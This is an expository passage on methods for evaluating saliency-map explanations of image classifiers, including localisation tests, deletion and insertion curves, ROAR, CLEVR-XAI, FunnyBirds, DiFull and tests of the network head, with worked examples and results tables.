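Unless a network can be read as a logical formula, we need evidence that an explanation reflects what the network computed, and no single test provides enough. For example, a program could pass two common tests without using any of the network's weights by assigning the whole cat score to one pixel at the centre of the photograph. This explanation is complete if the baseline scores zero. If the cat is in the middle of the picture, all the attribution also falls inside the cat's bounding box, the rectangle that marks where the object is.

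### Localisation

Localisation tests measure how well a map coincides with the object. The simplest is the pointing game, which counts how often the map's highest-valued pixel lies on the object. Arras and colleagues note that always pointing at the centre of the image scores well. Stricter tests compare the highlighted area with the object's whole outline, so they penalise a correct map if the network used only part of the object.

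All these tests assume that the network relied on the object. Arras and colleagues cite classifiers that failed to recognise a cow on a beach and reported a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. A faithful map of the sheep prediction has to highlight the landscape, since there is no sheep to draw a box around. Evidence can also be the absence of something. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a handwritten 3, which differs from an 8 by the missing strokes on its left side, so a good map may highlight the blank paper there.

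Grids of photographs from different classes don't need bounding boxes, but they rely on a similar assumption. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) shows a grid with two breeds of dog. A map that highlighted both dogs lost points, although it was arguably right because features of one dog affected the logit of the other breed.

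### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion tests use the network's own output instead of an annotator's box. We rank the regions of the image by their attributions and record the class score. Then we replace the top region with grey, a blur or random colours and record the score again. We continue down the ranking without restoring anything. If the ranking is good, the score falls quickly. Samek and colleagues summarise the curve by its average drop over $L$ steps, which they call the area over the perturbation curve:

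$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big].$$

Here $f$ is the class score and $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements. They then average the result over many images.

Insertion instead starts with a blank or heavily blurred image and restores the most important regions first, so a good ranking makes the score rise quickly.

For example, the cab and two wheels might be the only regions that matter in a photograph of a truck. The cab adds 1.5 to the truck score. One visible wheel adds 2, and the second adds nothing more. One explanation ranks the cab first, followed by the wheels. Another ranks one wheel first, then the cab, then the other wheel.

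| Test and ranking | Start | 1 region | 2 regions | 3 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, cab first | 3.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Deletion, wheel first | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Insertion, cab first | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Insertion, wheel first | 0 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The average drop during deletion is 1.63 with the cab first and 1.25 with a wheel first, so putting the cab first does better on this test. Putting a wheel first does better on insertion, where the average score is 2.25, compared with 2.13 for the cab. Hiding the cab lowers the score of a complete truck the most, while showing a wheel raises the score of an empty picture the most. Without interactions between the regions, the drop after deleting some of them would equal the score of those regions alone, and the two tests would always agree.

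Samek and colleagues ran the deletion test on 5,040 images from each of three collections. In each image, they replaced 100 regions of 9×9 pixels, or 15.7% of the image, with random colours, and they repeated this ten times to reduce the effect of chance. LRP had the largest average drop on all three collections, followed by deconvolution. Maps of absolute gradients came last.

The curves cover the whole network, but a photograph of a single cat is a weak test of the fully connected layers, because a map that is identical for every class can still do well. A better test uses a photograph of a cat and a truck and records the difference between the two logits. This difference falls fastest if the map separates evidence for "cat" from evidence for "truck", which is the function of the fully connected layers.

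### Unnatural images and retraining

A photograph with 100 squares of random colour is unlike anything in the training data, so its score may fall because the image is strange rather than because evidence is missing. Rao and colleagues add that a blanked-out patch can still influence the network through its shape and position.

One result in Samek and colleagues' study suggests that the performance of gradient maps depends on whether the images resemble the classifier's training data. They tested the maps on two sets of photographs, using the same classifier, trained on the MIT Places collection. The maps at first ranked regions better than chance on other images from MIT Places, but they did worse than chance on images from the SUN397 collection. Samek and colleagues attribute the difference to SUN397 lying outside the classifier's training data.

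ROAR, short for Remove and Retrain, trains the network on the altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. As Arras and colleagues describe it, the method takes the pixels that an explanation ranks as most important in each image, replaces them with the average colour, retrains the network and measures its accuracy. A second network is trained on images with randomly chosen pixels removed. If the explanation identified the important pixels, the first network should be less accurate than the second. By this standard, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than choosing pixels at random.

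Arras and colleagues object that the retrained network is not the one we wanted to explain. Suppose fur and whiskers always occur together and the original network uses only fur. A perfect explanation ranks the fur pixels highest, so ROAR removes them. The retrained network learns to use whiskers instead and its accuracy stays the same, so ROAR scores the perfect explanation as a failure. The objection is especially strong for the fully connected layers, because retraining replaces all their weights, and the original weights affect the result only through the ranking of the pixels.

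The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If a map covers a bird exactly, a retrained network can recognise the bird from the outline of the replaced pixels. ROAD (Remove and Debias), a method from 2022, fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and a little noise, which makes the outline harder to detect. ROAD doesn't retrain the network, so it tests the original and needs much less computation. However, the filled image is still not a natural photograph, and evidence such as the green of a lawn can survive the averaging.

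### Questions about synthetic scenes

Arras and colleagues test maps without altering images. Their benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, consists of 10,000 computer-generated scenes, each with three to ten simple objects on a grey surface, and questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. In 39,761 of the questions, the answer depends on a single object, so a good map should be bright on that object. Another 100,000 questions involve several objects.

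The network answers questions about images. Four convolutional layers process the image, four dense layers process pairs of positions from the feature maps together with the question, and three more dense layers score 28 possible answers. The network answered 98.2% of the single-object questions correctly.

The table gives the average share of each map's total value that fell on the right object, for correctly answered questions. The middle column covers only large objects, and in the last column every object in the scene counts as correct.

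| Method | Right object | Right object, large | Any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

These are best-case figures, because Arras and colleagues chose the highest-scoring settings for each method. Integrated gradients would have scored 0.27 with a black baseline instead of an average colour. Grad-CAM's score probably reflects its coarse grid as well as its averaged weights, since the score is much higher for large objects.

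The benchmark tests some of the dense layers, because the question enters the network there and determines which object matters. A method that ignored those layers would highlight every object equally. But the benchmark does little to test the last three layers, which choose between "red" and "blue". The right object is the same for both answers, and the scoring converts all attributions to positive numbers, so evidence against an answer counts as much as evidence for it.

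This may be why the best version of LRP used only positive contributions in every hidden layer. The same rule made maps for different classes nearly identical in deep classifiers. Scores were consistently lower when all the dense layers used the epsilon rule, which keeps negative contributions.

### Birds with missing parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) also alters images, but includes altered ones in the training data. The dataset has 50 species of artificial bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, rendered in 50,000 training images and 500 test images. Some training images show a bird with parts missing, and every species that has all the remaining parts counts as a correct answer. The network therefore learns to score incomplete birds, and removing a beak during a test produces an image similar to those it was trained on.

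One test removes each part in turn and records how much the logit changes. It compares these changes with the attributions, added up over each part:

$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac12 + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n,$$

where $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation for image $n$. A score of 1 means that the explanation always ranks the parts correctly, and 0.5 means that its ranking is unrelated to the actual changes.

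Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of methods and networks, including VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. All the methods did poorly on this test. They tended to find the parts that mattered but did not reliably show which mattered more. Hesse and colleagues suggest that one number per region may be too crude to describe the network.

This test covers the whole prediction because the logit includes the effect of the head, but it can't show where an error arose. Another of their tests examines the head more directly. It uses two other species that each share two parts with the bird in the image, with no overlap between the two pairs. The explanation for each species should give more weight to the parts that species shares with the bird. Both explanations start from the same feature maps, so only the head can make them differ. Replacing integrated gradients with their absolute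 values lowered the score on this test, which makes sense because negative values can mark parts that count against a species.

The methods that work on any network scored consistently higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, although VGG-16 has three dense layers and ResNet-50 has only one. A large head was evidently not the main obstacle here. The ranking of the methods also differed between the two networks. For example, RISE and gradient times input switched order.

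### Heads without a connection to part of the image

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao et al., 2022) introduced DiFull, a classifier design in which most of the image cannot affect the score. DiFull arranges four photographs in a 2×2 grid, runs each through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own head. The head for the top-left photograph has no connection to the other three photographs, much as the masked VGG had no connection to the bottom strip. The bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left one, so a method that highlights a class wherever it appears will highlight both.

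The evaluation used 2,000 maps per method for VGG-19, ResNet-152 and five other networks, with photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. A uniform map would place 25% of its value on the correct photograph. Gradient methods, LRP and LayerCAM were nearly perfect, and occlusion also did well. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM highlighted both copies of the class. RISE also performed poorly, because it gives positive values even to disconnected regions.

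This directly tests the connections between the feature maps and the head, but only those with zero weight. Rao and colleagues call a good result necessary but not sufficient, because the test can't check the attributions inside the connected photograph. Gradient times activation would pass even if it gave a connected cell the wrong sign, as it did in the one-cell head.

LRP's good result also depends on how the network computes its predictions. Rao and colleagues inserted an extra linear layer before the head, with two units that add up all the disconnected activations, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign. The two units cancel in the next layer, so every prediction stays the same. But the z-plus rule keeps only positive contributions, so it drops the negative one that cancels the positive one. If the connected features contribute 1 and the new units contribute +10 and −10,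 the rule assigns 10/11 of the relevance to the disconnected photographs. In their VGG-19 example, almost all the relevance moved to photographs that could not affect the score.

### Testing the head on its own

We can test an explanation of the head alone by changing the features that enter it, as perturbation methods do. We reset a set of features $S$ to the baseline, rerun only the head and measure how far the logit falls. We then compare this drop with the one the explanation predicts, $\sum_{i\in S} r_i$, where $r_i$ is its attribution for feature $i$.

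The table compares several explanations of the small network from the section on gradients, using a baseline of zero. A negative drop means the score rises.

| Explanation | First feature | Second feature | Both | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual drop | 1 | −4 | 1 | |
| Occlusion | 1 | −4 | −3 | 4 |
| Gradient times activation | 4 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.67 | −3.67 | 1 | 4 |
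| Shapley values | 3 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| z-plus rule | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Whole score to the second feature | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The test detects the arbitrary explanation in the last row, even though that explanation is complete, but it can't distinguish between the others. No pair of attributions could have a total error below 4. The separate drops add up to −3 but the joint drop is 1, so the errors of any explanation that adds its attributions must total at least the difference.

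With squared errors, Shapley values score 8, gradient times activation 10 and occlusion 16, although occlusion predicts both single-feature changes perfectly. It is therefore better to report the errors for single features and for groups separately. A rank correlation like the one in FunnyBirds would be less informative here, because every explanation except the last ranks the two features correctly.

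For VGG-16, a practical version would reset each of the 512 feature maps, then each of the 49 grid cells, then some random groups. The maps and cells together require only 561 runs of the head, each of which takes little compute. To explain why the network preferred one class to another, we can use the difference between their logits throughout.

A block of zeros may be unlike the inputs the head was trained on, so we can also replace a feature map with one copied from another photograph. The copied values are more realistic, though their combination with the remaining maps may still be unusual. The attributions should use the same replacement values as the test, since otherwise the two would measure the effects of different changes.

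The test is trivial for ResNet-50's linear head. With a single dense layer on flattened maps, it reveals the error caused by Grad-CAM's averaging. In the earlier 2×2 example, Grad-CAM predicts a drop of 4 from removing a row that has no effect.

### From features to pixels

The step from features to pixels needs a separate test. We can hide the pixels that a map highlights for one feature, such as fur, rerun only the convolutional layers, and measure how much the feature's activation changes, instead of the logit. We then compare this with the change from hiding an equally large area elsewhere. If the map highlights the cat, but the activation falls only when we hide the carpet, the map has the wrong pixels, even if the head's attribution is accurate. The altered images may still be unnatural, but the head can't add to the error because the test doesn't run it.

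Rao and colleagues' results show why the separation is useful. They treated the early layers as fixed preprocessing and applied the same methods at the pixels, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. On ordinary grids, where every photograph can affect the score, integrated gradients and gradient times input localised classes about as well as Grad-CAM when all three explained only the head. At the pixels, the first two methods' positive values were almost as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. The head was the same, so the error must come from tracing the score through the convolutional layers. In the disconnected networks, Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong photograph even at the last convolutional layer, so its error lies in how it accounts for the head.

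Noise is part of the problem with attributions at the pixels. When Rao and colleagues blurred integrated gradients with a window 129 pixels wide, the rank correlation between its localisation scores on VGG-19 and those of Grad-CAM at the last layer rose from 0.30 to 0.78. The same blur barely helped gradient times input on ResNet-152, or on a VGG-19 with batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation scrambles the signs of the contributions and moves the missing information into the biases. This may also help explain why methods did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50 in FunnyBirds.

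### How far do the tests agree?

Two measures of the same thing can rank explanation methods similarly, but different kinds of test agree much less. Arras and colleagues measured both the share of a map's value that lay on the right object and how many of the map's brightest pixels lay on it. Across the eleven methods in their results, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.94.

| Method | Right object in CLEVR-XAI | Disconnected heads | Randomised weights | ROAR |
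|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, mostly z-plus | 0.85 | nearly perfect | fails | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | nearly perfect | signs change, outline stays | no better than chance |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | nearly perfect | fails | no better than chance |
| Gradient | 0.49 | nearly perfect | passes | no better than chance |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | highlights both copies | passes | – |

Arras and colleagues conclude that randomisation and retraining are too far removed from the actual prediction to rank methods reliably. That is a fair criticism of ROAR. But their benchmark can't refute the finding that some methods ignore the last layers, because a map can highlight the right sphere without showing why "red" scored higher than "blue".

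Results from 2025 and 2026 have not settled the ranking of methods either. When Gairola and colleagues compared training losses, the localisation and deletion results agreed under LRP but not consistently under other methods. The integrated gradients variants described earlier have overlapping fidelity scores, which also give little basis for ranking them. Composite scores, like the one Domeniconi and colleagues used for RefineCAM, make it easier to pick a best method, but two methods can get the same composite score while failing different tests.
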